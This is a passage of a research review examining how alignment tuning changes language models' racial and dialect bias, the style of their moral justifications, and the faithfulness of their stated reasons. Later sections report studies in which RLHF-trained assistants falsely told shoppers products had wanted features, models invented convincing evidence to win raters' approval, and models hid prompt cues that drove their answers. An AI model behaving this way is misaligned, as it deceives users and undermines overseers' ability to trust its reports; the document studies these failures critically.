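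That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. The rise in the strength of the dialect stereotypes, from 0.153 to 0.187, was not statistically significant. But the reported test implies only nine measurements per model, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −0.02 to 0.09, so the data are compatible with both no change and an increase of more than half. As with the certainty effect, the two models may also differ in ways that OpenAI did not disclose.

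### Less explicit bias, more implicit bias

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B with Meta's tuned version of it. They wrote 9,232 prompts in matched pairs. In an implicit prompt, they might ask the model to assign "black" and "white" to "grenade" and "walkman", using each label once. In the explicit version, they asked how far the model agreed that one label is more related to "grenade" and the other to "walkman". Other pairs contrasted negative with positive adjectives, and guilt with innocence.

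| Test | Score without bias | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with linking "black" to the negative word | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit: assigns "black" to the negative word | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

On the implicit test, the distance from an unbiased score nearly tripled, from 14 points to 41.

The increase from 64% to 91.4% may partly reflect a better grasp of the task. The base model's 49.6% on the explicit test is about what random agreement would produce. If it also answered some of the implicit prompts at random, its implicit score would have been pulled toward 50%. A model with exactly the tuned model's associations that understood only about a third of the prompts and answered the rest at random would score 0.34 × 91.4% + 0.66 × 50%, or 64%, which matches the base model's score. A few neutral examples in the prompt would have tested this possibility,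 as they did for base Mistral and the certainty effect.

Sun and colleagues also had each model give its single most likely answer, so a model that favoured the stereotyped pairing by 51% to 49% on every prompt would score 100%, the same as a model that was certain each time. The result is good evidence of what the tuned model writes, but weaker evidence that tuning strengthened the association itself.

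### Does the tuned model read "black" as a colour?

Two other conditions make the 91.4% figure harder to interpret. When the prompt told the tuned model to consider black and white "purely as colors", it scored 93.6%, almost the same as before. When racial names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the two words, its score fell to 38.5%. A score below 50% could mean that the model gave the negative word to the White name more often, but refusals could also have lowered the score, because the scoring counts every non-stereotyped response as unbiased.

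Sun and colleagues looked inside a smaller pair, Llama 3 8B and its tuned version, using activation patching. As a model processes text, each layer turns each word into a list of numbers called activations. The researchers saved the activations for "black" and "white" from the word-association prompts. They then gave the model a new prompt asking whether a placeholder word referred to race or colour, and replaced the placeholder's activations with the saved ones. If the saved activations carry the meaning of a colour, the answer "color" should become more likely. They repeated this for every layer and calculated

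$$r_{\text{blind}} = \Delta P_{\text{color}} - \Delta P_{\text{race}}$$

where each $\Delta P$ is the average change in that answer's probability. A positive score points to colour and a negative one to race.

| Source of the activations | Base 8B | Tuned 8B |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" in word association | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| The same words, described as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Racial names | −0.038 | −0.345 |

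The tuned model processed the ambiguous words almost exactly as it processed words explicitly described as colours, and the layer-by-layer results for the two conditions correlated at 0.94. Sun and colleagues propose that when a model does not represent race, the safeguards it learned in tuning do not activate, so it produces the stereotyped pairing.

The table is stronger evidence that the tuned model reads "black" and "white" as colours than that tuning caused it to do so. The base model's scores are close to zero even for names like "DeShawn", which cannot refer to a colour. The test may not work well on the base model. In that case, its near-zero score for "black" and "white" doesn't show that it represented both meanings.

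The explanation about safeguards also fits the 8B model less well than the 70B model. After tuning, the 8B model still gave biased answers to 61.1% of explicit prompts, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model. The patching test showed race and colour about equally represented on these prompts, so representing race to some extent was evidently not enough to prevent biased answers.

### How much of the 91.4% is racial bias?

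If the tuned model reads "black" as a colour, its answers may reflect the colour's associations with death and gloom rather than a view of Black people. A rough calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose the model reads the words as racial in a share $w$ of prompts, and then behaves as it does with names. In the rest, it reads them as colours. Then

$$91.4 = 38.5\,w + 93.6\,(1-w)$$

which gives $w \approx 0.04$. On these assumptions, the racial reading accounts for only about one prompt in 25, and it lowers the score. None of the excess over 50% would then require a racial stereotype.

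The assumptions are debatable. Names may trigger caution the model learned in tuning, so 38.5% may understate the association it would otherwise show. An instruction to think of colours may not remove racial associations, because pretraining text uses the same words for colours and racial groups. Colour also explains an association with weapons less well than one with gloomy adjectives, since cameras and wallets are often black too.

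Sun and colleagues defend their measure by defining an association as biased if a reader could plausibly interpret it as racial. That standard is reasonable for a product, because a user who sees "black – guilty" may be hurt whatever produced it, but it is poor for predicting how the model will treat a Black job applicant. For that purpose, the 91.4% does not measure racial bias, and the result for names is more relevant.

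Other studies also find weaker racial bias when the cue is a name. Bai and colleagues found their strongest racial associations with the words "black" and "dark" and weaker ones with African and Arab names. In *Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), six tuned models were given a list of five White and five Black names and chose one to go with a good word and another to go with a bad word. They made the stereotyped choice, a White name for the good word and a Black name for the bad one, 27% to 46% of the time. Picking two names at random would produce that choice 28% of the time. Always picking one name from each group, in random order, would produce it 50% of the time, so these results are weak evidence of racial bias.

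Implicit bias doesn't depend on the double meaning of "black", though. The same six models made stereotyped choices 73% to 100% of the time when matching men and women to occupations, a task that doesn't involve colour. The objection doesn't apply to the dialect results either.

Results from newer models also suggest that the ambiguity matters. Apsel and Jones ran the word-association test with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning reduced the average score from 0.59 to 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.1 but left Llama 3.3 70B unchanged at 0.46. Across models, it reduced the association between race and guilt the most and the association involving skin-tone words, such as "dark" and "light", the least. Apsel and Jones suggest that the skin-tone association is harder to correct because the words have common meanings unrelated to people.

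A cleaner test would separate the two meanings of "black" within the prompt. *Sense Embeddings are also Biased* (2022) does this with sentences such as "Black people are arrogant" and "The black dress is ugly", each paired with a favourable counterpart. If tuning strengthened the unfavourable association only in the dress sentences, it would be affecting the colour meaning. Researchers could check this by comparing the probabilities that a base model and its tuned version assign to the final words of such sentences.

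### Training the model instead of downloading it

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, did the preference training themselves, so they knew what separated their base model from its tuned versions. They started from Llama 3 8B and used Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. Besides DPO, they tried ORPO, which also learns directly from preferred and rejected answers, and RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning with a reward model. They then ran the dialect test. For texts with matched meanings, the score for a trait $t$ is

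$$q(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{p(t\mid x_i)}{p(t\mid y_i)}$$

where $x_i$ is a text in African American English and $y_i$ is its equivalent in standard English. A positive score links the trait with the African American dialect. The table gives averages for unfavourable, neutral and favourable traits, combining matched and unmatched texts. The last column, the unfavourable score minus the favourable one, shows how far a model's picture of the dialect's speakers leans toward the negative.

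| Model | Unfavourable | Neutral | Favourable | Negative lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.353 | −0.025 | 0.230 | 0.123 |
| After RLOO | 0.426 | 0.003 | 0.281 | 0.145 |
| After ORPO | 0.606 | 0.070 | 0.371 | 0.235 |
| After DPO | 0.551 | −0.031 | 0.238 | 0.313 |
| Meta's tuned version | 0.152 | −0.146 | −0.029 | 0.181 |

The base model linked both very bad and very good traits with African American English and neutral ones with standard English. All three methods left this general pattern in place, so Barnhart and colleagues describe covert bias as resistant to training, but the strength of the associations changed. In the base model, an unfavourable trait was about 42% more probable following African American English than following standard English ($e^{0.353} \approx 1.42$). After DPO, it was about 73% more probable.

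Meta's version looks best in the first column, but tuning had moved nearly all traits, including favourable ones, toward standard English. The model's negative lean was slightly larger than the base model's. The table gives no margins of error, and each method had only one training run, so small differences like this may be noise.

The training was also fairly light. It adjusted only a small part of the model. ORPO and RLOO barely raised the scores that a separate reward model gave the model's answers. DPO raised them from 0.062 to 0.071, while Meta's version reached 0.095. Heavier training might have changed the bias more.

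Zhao and colleagues took a similar approach with word association. They trained two small Llama 3.2 base models using DPO and tested them every 100 steps. Explicit bias fell to almost nothing, while implicit bias stayed within a narrow range.

| | Sun and colleagues | Barnhart and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B |
| Tuning | Meta's full process | Preference training by the researchers | DPO by the researchers |
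| Cue | "Black" and "white" | Dialect | Names and other group words |
| Measure | Most likely pairing | Probabilities of traits | Most likely pairing |
| Indirect bias after tuning | Much higher | Same pattern, often stronger | Roughly stable |

Several differences could explain why only the first study found a large increase. Meta's process included far more training, and the 70B model is much larger than the others. Forcing a model to choose can also exaggerate a slight preference, although it produced no increase in the small models that Zhao and colleagues trained.

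The two kinds of test probably disagree mainly because "black" and "white" can also be read as colours. Meta's tuned Llama 3 8B gave stereotyped pairings for these words 97.3% of the time, yet it showed only a moderate link between African American English and unfavourable traits, weaker than its base model's. A dialect doesn't have the same ambiguity, and the word-association score fell when Sun and colleagues made the model treat the words as racial. To settle the matter, researchers would need to run both tests on the same base model, on versions saved after each stage of tuning, and with names as well as colour words.

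### How the answer depends on the task

In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent tuned models on seven tasks covering nine kinds of group, including gender, race, religion, caste and accent. They argue that alignment suppresses stereotypes on tasks that look like bias tests but leaves them in place elsewhere. The table shows how often three of the models chose the stereotyped option when they answered.

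| Task | Type | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Grok 4.1 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose who gets a role or resource | Explicit | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Say which of two sentences is more plausible | Explicit | 16% | 70% | 77% |
| Write a short comparison | Mixed | 47% | 32% | 72% |
| Complete a sentence | Implicit | 87% | 57% | 99% |
| Fill in a blank with a group | Implicit | 99% | 100% | 99% |
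| Choose how a story continues | Implicit | 15% | 25% | 33% |
| Assign two people to two roles | Implicit | 48% | 7% | 96% |

In four of the seven models, average bias was higher on explicit tasks than on implicit ones. GPT-5.4-mini was most biased on an explicit task and least biased on an implicit one.

Some of the variation comes from the design of the tasks. Kumar and colleagues treat 50% as neutral in every task, but the story task offers a stereotyped, a neutral and an irrelevant option, so random guessing would give 33%. The plausibility task always puts the disadvantaged group in the first sentence, so a model that prefers the second sentence would look fair. The role task's prompt includes the instruction to decide "based on common societal perceptions", which amounts to a request to report a stereotype rather than avoid one.

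Refusals also affect the scores, because the percentages leave them out. When filling in blanks about caste, the models refused 8.7% of prompts with negative descriptions, such as "polluted", and 1.0% of those with positive ones, such as "pure". For race, the figures were 13.6% and 3.4%. A model that refuses to call one group polluted but calls another pure still ranks the two groups, and a test with only negative descriptions would miss that.

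Kumar and colleagues included no base models, so they did not measure the change that the word "redirected" in their title describes. Their evidence does show that one indirect task cannot substitute for the others. A tuned model could look less biased than its base model on role assignment and more biased on sentence completion, and averaging the two scores would hide both changes.

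## Judging the style of a moral justification

When a model gives moral advice, people read its reasons as well as its choice, and the most visible result of tuning may be a change in how those reasons sound. Researchers can measure style from the text alone, but they need other tests to check whether the reasons are faithful.

### What to record

Suppose someone asks whether to leave a work call to help a roommate. A tuned model replies, "This is a difficult situation. Loyalty to a friend matters, but so does keeping a professional commitment, and it may be best to consider both." A base model continues the same prompt with "No, your boss would be furious."

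The first reply names two principles and hedges, but gives no answer. The second gives a clear answer with one crude reason. Most readers would find the first more thoughtful, although it contains no position they could disagree with. A useful description of style covers at least six features.

| Feature | What to record | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Which ones the text names, and how many | The prompt may suggest some |
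| Hedging | Phrases such as "may" or "some would argue" | Honest doubt and evasion use the same words |
| Length | Number of words | The prompt may ask for detail |
| Structure | Lists, headings, whether it weighs both sides | Chat training teaches formatting on every topic |
| Moral vocabulary | Moral terms per 100 words | Raw counts rise with length |
| Fit | Whether the reasons support the choice | Vague reasons fit any choice |

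Length needs particular care because *A Long Way To Go* (2023) found that preference training tends to increase it. The number of principles a model cites also depends on how many the prompt lists. Kucuk and Kocyigit (2023) found this in *Western, Religious or Spiritual*, where they asked five tuned models to advise on 100 everyday dilemmas using principles from three traditions. The models chose Western principles about 75% of the time.

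Fit is the only feature in the table that involves both the choice and the wording. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked it directly in *Pull or Not to Pull?*. They gave 14 tuned models 27 versions of the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley, usually saving some people but killing others. Each model answered "yes" or "no" and then explained its answer. The researchers read the explanations and flagged contradictions, such as an argument against pulling the lever after a "yes".

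Explanations conflicted with the answer 8% of the time when the prompt included no moral theory, 5% when it told models to follow utilitarianism, and 14% when it told them to follow deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results. Ding and colleagues found that models often cited the rule against harming innocents but chose by counting lives when the stakes were high.

A low conflict rate is only a minimum standard. The models had to give their answer first, so a model could pick one for any reason and then write an explanation that fits it perfectly.

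### High-stage reasons from every model

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg classified moral reasoning into six stages. In one of his dilemmas, a man named Heinz must decide whether to save his dying wife by stealing a drug he cannot afford. "He would go to prison" is a Stage 1 reason, "people must obey the law" is Stage 4, and "her right to life outweighs the owner's right to property" is Stage 5 or 6. Kohlberg scored the reason rather than the choice, so a person can argue for or against stealing at any stage.

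In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied these stages to 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Ministral 8B. They gave the models six dilemmas: Heinz, the trolley problem, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. The prompts asked for a plain answer, step-by-step reasoning, or an answer in the role of a moral philosopher. Other language models then assigned a stage to each of more than 600 responses.

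| Stage | Typical concern | Models | Human figure used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | Self-interest | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | Rules and social order | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | Rights and agreed principles | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | Universal principles | 31% | 5% |

The two highest stages account for 86% of the models' responses, compared with 20% in the human figures. Every model's average stage was between 5.00 and 6.00. The overall average rose from 5.20 with plain prompts to 5.61 with the philosopher role, but this difference was not statistically significant. The average also varied little between dilemmas.

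Kasat and colleagues call this pattern "moral ventriloquism". They propose that alignment training teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads to it in people.

They also measured the association between reasons and choices using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (one variable determines the other). The result was 0.61, which is fairly strong. But some models, most notably GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers class as lower-stage. They call this "moral decoupling" and consider it a logical inconsistency.

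Neither result says much about fit. Cramér's V ignores direction. For a table with two rows and two columns, it is

$$V = \frac{|ad-bc|}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of Stage 5 responses that break and follow a rule, and $c$ and $d$ are the same for Stage 6. If 80 of 100 Stage 5 responses break the rule and 20 of 100 Stage 6 responses do, $V$ is 0.6. If the two stages swap places, $V$ is still 0.6. A strong association therefore shows that reasons and choices vary together, but not that the reasons support the choices.

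The evidence of decoupling is also weak because the paper treats rule-breaking as the natural result of high-stage reasoning, though such reasoning can also support following a rule. Nearly all the models followed the rule in the doctor's dilemma, and a model can defend telling a patient the truth by citing the patient's right to know, which is a high-stage reason. The direct check that Ding and colleagues used would separate such cases from those where a model's reasoning and choice really conflict.

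### Did alignment training cause the style?

Kasat and colleagues cannot show that alignment training raised the models' stage of moral reasoning, as they partly acknowledge, because all 13 models had already been tuned. They compared general-purpose tuned models, confusingly labeled "Base-RLHF", with models tuned for coding or for reasoning, and found that the type of training had no significant effect on stage (p = 0.065). This doesn't rule out an effect of alignment training, because the comparison would also find no difference if every kind of tuning raised the stage by the same amount.

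The p-value also depends on treating 234 observations, 18 from each model, as independent, although the evidence about training types comes from 13 models at most. Among the largest models, those tuned for reasoning scored significantly higher than general-purpose ones. But of the two reasoning models named in the paper, Qwen3-235B averaged 6.00, while DeepSeek R1 averaged 5.33, less than the general-purpose DeepSeek V3.1 at 5.50. The apparent benefit of reasoning training may therefore come from a single model.

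Pretraining is an alternative explanation for these scores. Textbooks and philosophy articles discuss the Heinz and trolley dilemmas at length, mostly in terms of rights and principles. A base model that continued such a text in the same style might also score 5 or 6. Most people have not read much about the Heinz dilemma before they answer it.

The scoring may be circular too. Raters are likely to reward answers that mention dignity, rights and fairness, which is also the kind of language Kohlberg's highest stages describe. The judges, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3, were tuned models and may favor the same language. Their average scores were close, between 5.35 and 5.47, but similar averages don't show that they agreed on individual responses, and a shared bias could produce agreement anyway. No human coders checked the stages the judges assigned.

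Kasat and colleagues answer the charge of circularity by citing Qwen3-30B Coder, which presumably received less moral training and which they say used a sparser moral vocabulary and had a lower average stage. The first point is weak because their measure counts the distinct moral words in each response, and coding models wrote shorter responses (an average of 198 words, against 241 for general-purpose models and 387 for reasoning models). The second point conflicts with their own results, in which the coding model averaged 5.33 and the general-purpose Qwen3-32B averaged 5.00.

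Other figures in the paper are also inconsistent. The paper gives the distance between the models' stages and the human ones as 0.20 to 0.76 in one place and as above 0.60 for every model in another. It reports consistency across dilemmas above 0.90 for all models in the main text, but describes it as "notably low" for DeepSeek V3.1 in a caption.

The headline figure of 86% may be too low. The distribution in the table above implies an average stage of 5.12, but the 13 models' reported averages have a mean of 5.38. A chart of individual models shows Stage 4 responses only for Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o, at about 11% each, and nothing below Stage 4. That would put about 98% of responses in the top two stages, though the chart may summarise several responses at a time, which would hide rare low scores. By either figure, a large majority of responses use high-stage language.

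The human comparison is less well supported. The paper attributes its human figures to the Moral Machine study and "the broader moral development literature". The Moral Machine recorded which lives people chose to save, not their reasons, so it can't provide a distribution of Kohlberg stages.

A model's reasons aren't empty just because it didn't move through the stages of moral development as people do. It has no childhood, so nobody should expect it to begin with fear of punishment and progress to later stages. A user needs to know whether the reasons bear on the choice.

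### What a base-versus-tuned study would need

A study of how tuning affects moral style should start with pairs of base and tuned models, ideally with checkpoints between training stages. The first difficulty is getting a base model to write a justification at all. Kucuk and Kocyigit tried the base version of Mistral 7B but dropped it because they could not control its output with prompts.

A few worked examples in the prompt would probably help a base model, as they did for base Mistral in the tests of the certainty effect, but it will copy their style along with their format. If the examples mention autonomy and fairness, its answers will too. Researchers could write one set of examples in everyday language and another in formal language, on subjects unrelated to morality, and give both sets to both models. If the models differ with both sets, the difference is more likely to come from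 tuning. Researchers would also need to run the tuned model without examples to show what users normally see.

New dilemmas would be better than famous ones, because neither model could repeat a textbook discussion of them. People should answer the same dilemmas under the same instructions, and human coders should score all the justifications without knowing who or what wrote them. The coders could then read each justification alongside its choice and judge separately how well the two fit.

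The study would also need enough pairs. If researchers simply counted how many of 13 pairs moved to a higher stage, at least 11 would have to move in the same direction for the result to be significant at the 5% level. If tuned models scored higher only because they wrote more, the difference should shrink among responses of similar length.

No published study described here meets all these conditions. Two before-and-after studies show how further preference training can change the way a model argues, but neither concerns moral dilemmas or starts from an untuned model.

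### Training an assistant to please shoppers

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, looked for four forms of it in language models:

- empty rhetoric, which is fluent but adds nothing
- weasel words, such as "studies suggest", which avoid a firm statement
- paltering, which means using true statements to mislead
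- unverified claims, which assert something without evidence

These labels also apply to moral justifications. "Many ethicists would agree" is a weasel phrase if the writer cannot name any, and mentioning only the harms of acting is a kind of paltering.

In the main experiment, a shopping assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The customer wants a certain feature, such as an OLED screen. The assistant's private information either shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it doesn't, or doesn't mention the feature. The table gives the share of answers claiming that the cheapest product had the feature.

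| Private information | Llama 2 7B before | Llama 2 7B after | Llama 3 8B before | Llama 3 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 76.5% | 94.5% | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 22.3% | 79.1% | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 18.8% | 70.9% | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After RLHF, both models usually told customers what they hoped to hear, even when the private information contradicted it. Over 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating. All four forms of bullshit also became more common, with reported increases of 57.8% for paltering, 55.6% for unverified claims, 39.8% for empty rhetoric and 26.8% for weasel words. The loss caused by paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89, on a scale where a purchase is worth between −1 and 1.

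Liang and colleagues also asked whether the models had become confused about the products or had merely stopped reporting what they represented as true. They put the question about the feature in multiple-choice form and read the probability $p$ that the model gave to the feature being present. They then compared $p$ with the model's claim to the customer, $y$, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Their Bullshit Index is

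$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p,y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. An index of 0 means that claims follow the model's own probabilities closely, and 1 means that they are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, from which the paper concludes that the models became less committed to reporting the truth rather than less able to recognise it.

However, the index can also rise when a model only lowers its threshold for claiming the feature. Suppose a model's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it claims the feature whenever $p$ is above 0.5. Its index is 0.13. If the threshold drops to 0.1, the index rises to 0.48, even though every claim still depends entirely on $p$. A rise of 0.285 could therefore mean that the models answered "yes" at much lower values of $p$, which would still mislead customers but is a different fault from answering "yes" regardless of $p$.

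How far these findings apply to ordinary alignment training depends partly on how the models were trained. They came from an earlier paper by most of the same team, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). *RLHS* describes training on thousands of shopping conversations, using preferences from a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, that played the customer in place of real people. This simulated customer rated each conversation before finding out what it had bought, which rewarded false optimism. When the researchers showed it the outcome first, the trained assistant became much more truthful, so the fault came largely from asking for approval too early.

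The "before" models also weren't strictly base models, judging by the published examples, in which they already write "I'm happy to help you with that!" The study therefore measures the effect of a narrow extra round of preference training. That effect was much smaller outside shopping. On questions about politics and human rights, the study's closest test to moral advice, weasel words increased by 9.8% and paltering by 4.1%.

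The labels are also uncertain, because human raters hardly agreed about which answers contained each form of bullshit. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was between 0.03 and 0.18. The language model that did the labelling matched the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time. The results for false claims about products are more reliable, since those claims can be checked against the private information.

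Prompting for step-by-step reasoning made several tuned models use more empty rhetoric and more paltering, which suggests that a longer justification can be less honest. For GPT-4o mini, empty rhetoric increased by 20.9% and paltering by 11.5%.

### Persuading raters of wrong answers

In an earlier study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real people as judges. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. They then trained it further by RLHF, once with a reward model for this task and once with a general one. They did something similar with a programming model. The judges had three minutes for an answer about a story and ten for a program.

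| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF raised overall approval by 6 to 14 points but made the models hardly any more accurate. Before RLHF, the story model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed its mistakes. Afterwards, it argued more consistently for the answer it gave, and its invented evidence was more believable.

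The study is now more useful as history than as an estimate of what RLHF normally does. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of questions were unanswerable. The reward model received none of the story text, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right.

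They reran the version with the general reward model, using the newer Llama 3.1 and giving both models the full story. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. They did not repeat the task-specific version, the programming experiment or the tests with human judges. They also accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. Their result suggests that RLHF rewards persuasion mainly when the judge has no good way to check the answer.

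That condition often holds for moral advice. A rater can check the logic and facts of an argument for staying on the call, but has no answer key. In this respect, the rater is more like the reward model without the story than the one with it. Moral justifications may therefore be unusually prone to this problem, though nobody has run the same experiment on them.

Newer models can also learn to persuade at the expense of truth when they are rewarded only for persuasion. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes training Qwen3 models solely to change a listener's beliefs. In games with a stubborn listener, the models went from making about one invented claim per game to more than six within 100 training steps. This is an extreme case, since ordinary preference training also rewards many other qualities.

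### How people rate AI justifications

People often like moral justifications written by AI. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 299 US adults moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without naming the source. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every dimension, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness. When asked afterwards which evaluations came from the AI, they did better than chance, perhaps partly because the AI's seemed superior. The researchers warned that people might uncritically accept harmful moral guidance from AI.

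Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) found a more mixed pattern in a later experiment, *A moral Turing test*. They collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two old OpenAI models, DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003. New participants then judged the answers without knowing who had written them.

Participants agreed more with people than with models on non-moral questions, and about equally with both on impersonal dilemmas, such as diverting a trolley. On personal dilemmas, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the trolley, they agreed more with the models. This difference was statistically significant for DaVinci-003, which had undergone RLHF, but not for DaVinci-002. The pattern is consistent with preference training making justifications more agreeable, but significance for only one model doesn't prove that the two models differ.

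It's also unclear how much the justifications mattered, because Garcia and colleagues averaged agreement with the verdict and agreement with the reasons into one score. DaVinci-003 was less willing than people to endorse harming someone in personal dilemmas. Participants who shared that reluctance may have agreed with its verdicts regardless of the reasons given.

Two further results show that approval depends on more than the quality of the argument. Participants agreed less with answers they believed came from AI, whether or not that belief was correct. And when the researchers had a model shorten DaVinci-002's answers and add typing errors, participants no longer favored the AI's answers in personal dilemmas. However, the rewriting may also have changed some of the content, and neither length nor typing errors predicted agreement on its own.

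The more basic reason approval is weak evidence of soundness is that preference training is designed to increase it. Suppose raters approve 90% of sound justifications. If they also approve 47% of unsound ones, as in the story task before RLHF with the general reward, then approval multiplies the odds that a justification is sound by 1.9. If they approve 70% of unsound ones, as they did after that training, it multiplies the odds by only 1.3. The 90% is an assumption, but with any fixed figure, approval becomes weaker evidence as a model gets better at winning approval for unsound justifications.

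### The case for stating principles

None of this means that a model should give cruder reasons. Kucuk and Kocyigit point out that "everyone is doing it" is not a sufficient moral justification, and that philosophers look for principles that apply beyond a single case. Stating a principle also helps readers, who can test it on other cases even if it played no part in producing the answer.

If a model advises staying on the call because people should keep their commitments, the reader can ask what it would advise if the commitment had been to the roommate. If it still advises staying on the call, either the principle or the advice has to change. The reader can also dispute "Your boss would be furious", but mostly by arguing about the boss. A justification in terms of rights and duties can also remind the user of people they have forgotten, such as a patient whose wishes nobody asked about.

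This defence works only for principles that rule something out. "We should respect everyone's dignity" can support either telling a patient the truth or sparing them distress. Citing a principle can also make a bad choice seem respectable. When Kucuk and Kocyigit presented immoral acts as religiously motivated, GPT-3.5 models became more likely to call them acceptable.

Researchers could test how informative a justification is by removing its verdict and asking readers which option it supports. If readers identify the model's choice 95% of the time, the stated principles clearly favor one option. If there are two equally common options and readers identify the choice 50% of the time, they are doing no better than chance, and the principles don't help them tell which option the model chose. Running this test on a base model and its tuned version would show whether tuning had made the reasons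 more informative or had only made them sound loftier.

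## Testing whether the stated reasons are the ones that drove the answer

A model's stated reasons can support its answer without having influenced it. Suppose a model rejects a job applicant because of their name, then gives a sensible explanation based on their lack of experience. To find the effect of the name, a researcher has to change it and ask again.

### Adding a cue and taking it away

The usual test of faithfulness has four steps:

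1. Write a prompt containing a cue that might influence the answer.
2. Write a counterfactual prompt that is identical except that the cue is missing or neutral.
3. Collect answers to both prompts and measure how far the cue moves them.
4. Count how often the justification mentions the cue's influence.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this form of the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They found that models such as GPT-3.5 followed cues in the prompt but didn't mention the cues when explaining their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues studied models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. They concluded that this reasoning doesn't always reveal what drove the answer.

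Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, describe a model that correctly chose "Mississippian" when asked which culture people once called the temple-mound builders. It switched to "Hohokam" when the prompt added that a Stanford professor favoured that option. In one response, the model faithfully acknowledged this cue, writing that Mississippian seemed the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. Another response was unfaithful because it left out the cue and asserted that the Hohokam were known for their temple mounds.

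Acknowledgement rates depend on which responses a study counts. Suppose a cue changes 20 of 100 answers, and the justifications for 10 of those 20 mention it. Chua and Evans count only the changed answers, so they would report 50%. Ferreira and colleagues count all responses, so they would report 10%. Rates from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

Some answers also change by chance. Chua and Evans found that models switched answers about 1% to 5% of the time without a cue, while the cues typically produced switches 10% to 30% of the time. If a cue appears to switch 10% of answers, but 3% would have switched to the same option anyway, then the cue did not influence 30% of the answers it appeared to switch, so even a perfectly faithful model would score only 70%. Running the counterfactual prompt twice shows how often answers change by chance.

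### What a mention is worth

A model can mention a cue without having used it. It could get a perfect acknowledgement rate by repeating the whole prompt in every justification, so researchers also need to count mentions of cues that didn't change the answer.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, tested this by inserting a random adjective or adverb into a question and recording whether the answer changed and whether the explanation contained the new word. Let $t$ be the share of explanations that mention the word when it changed the answer, and $f$ the share that mention it when it didn't. A model that repeats everything has $t = f = 1$, so the difference $t - f$ is zero, which shows that its mentions don't depend on whether the word changed the answer.

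Siegel and colleagues also summarised the two rates as a correlation between mentioning a word and being influenced by it, which can be written as

$$\phi = (t-f)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m(1-m)}}$$

where $p$ is the share of insertions that changed the answer and $m$ is the share of all explanations that mention the inserted word. This correlation favours short explanations when influential words are rare. On one dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of Qwen2.5-72B. With $p$ at that level, a wordy model with $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.4$ scores 0.10, while a terse one with $t = 0.4$ and $f = 0.1$ scores 0.12. The terse model wins although it leaves out most of the words that mattered. Since tuning often changes how much a model writes, it is safer to report $t$ and $f$ separately.

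Marking adds another source of error, because researchers usually have a second language model decide whether a justification acknowledges the cue. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with hints. When Claude Sonnet was the judge, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think acknowledged the hints in 81.0% of the answers they influenced, and Qwen3.5-27B did so in 68.3%. A two-stage marking procedure reversed the order, with 71.9% for OLMo and 98.9% for Qwen. Researchers comparing a base model with its tuned version should therefore mark some responses from both by hand, since the judge model may be better at reading the tuned model's tidy prose.

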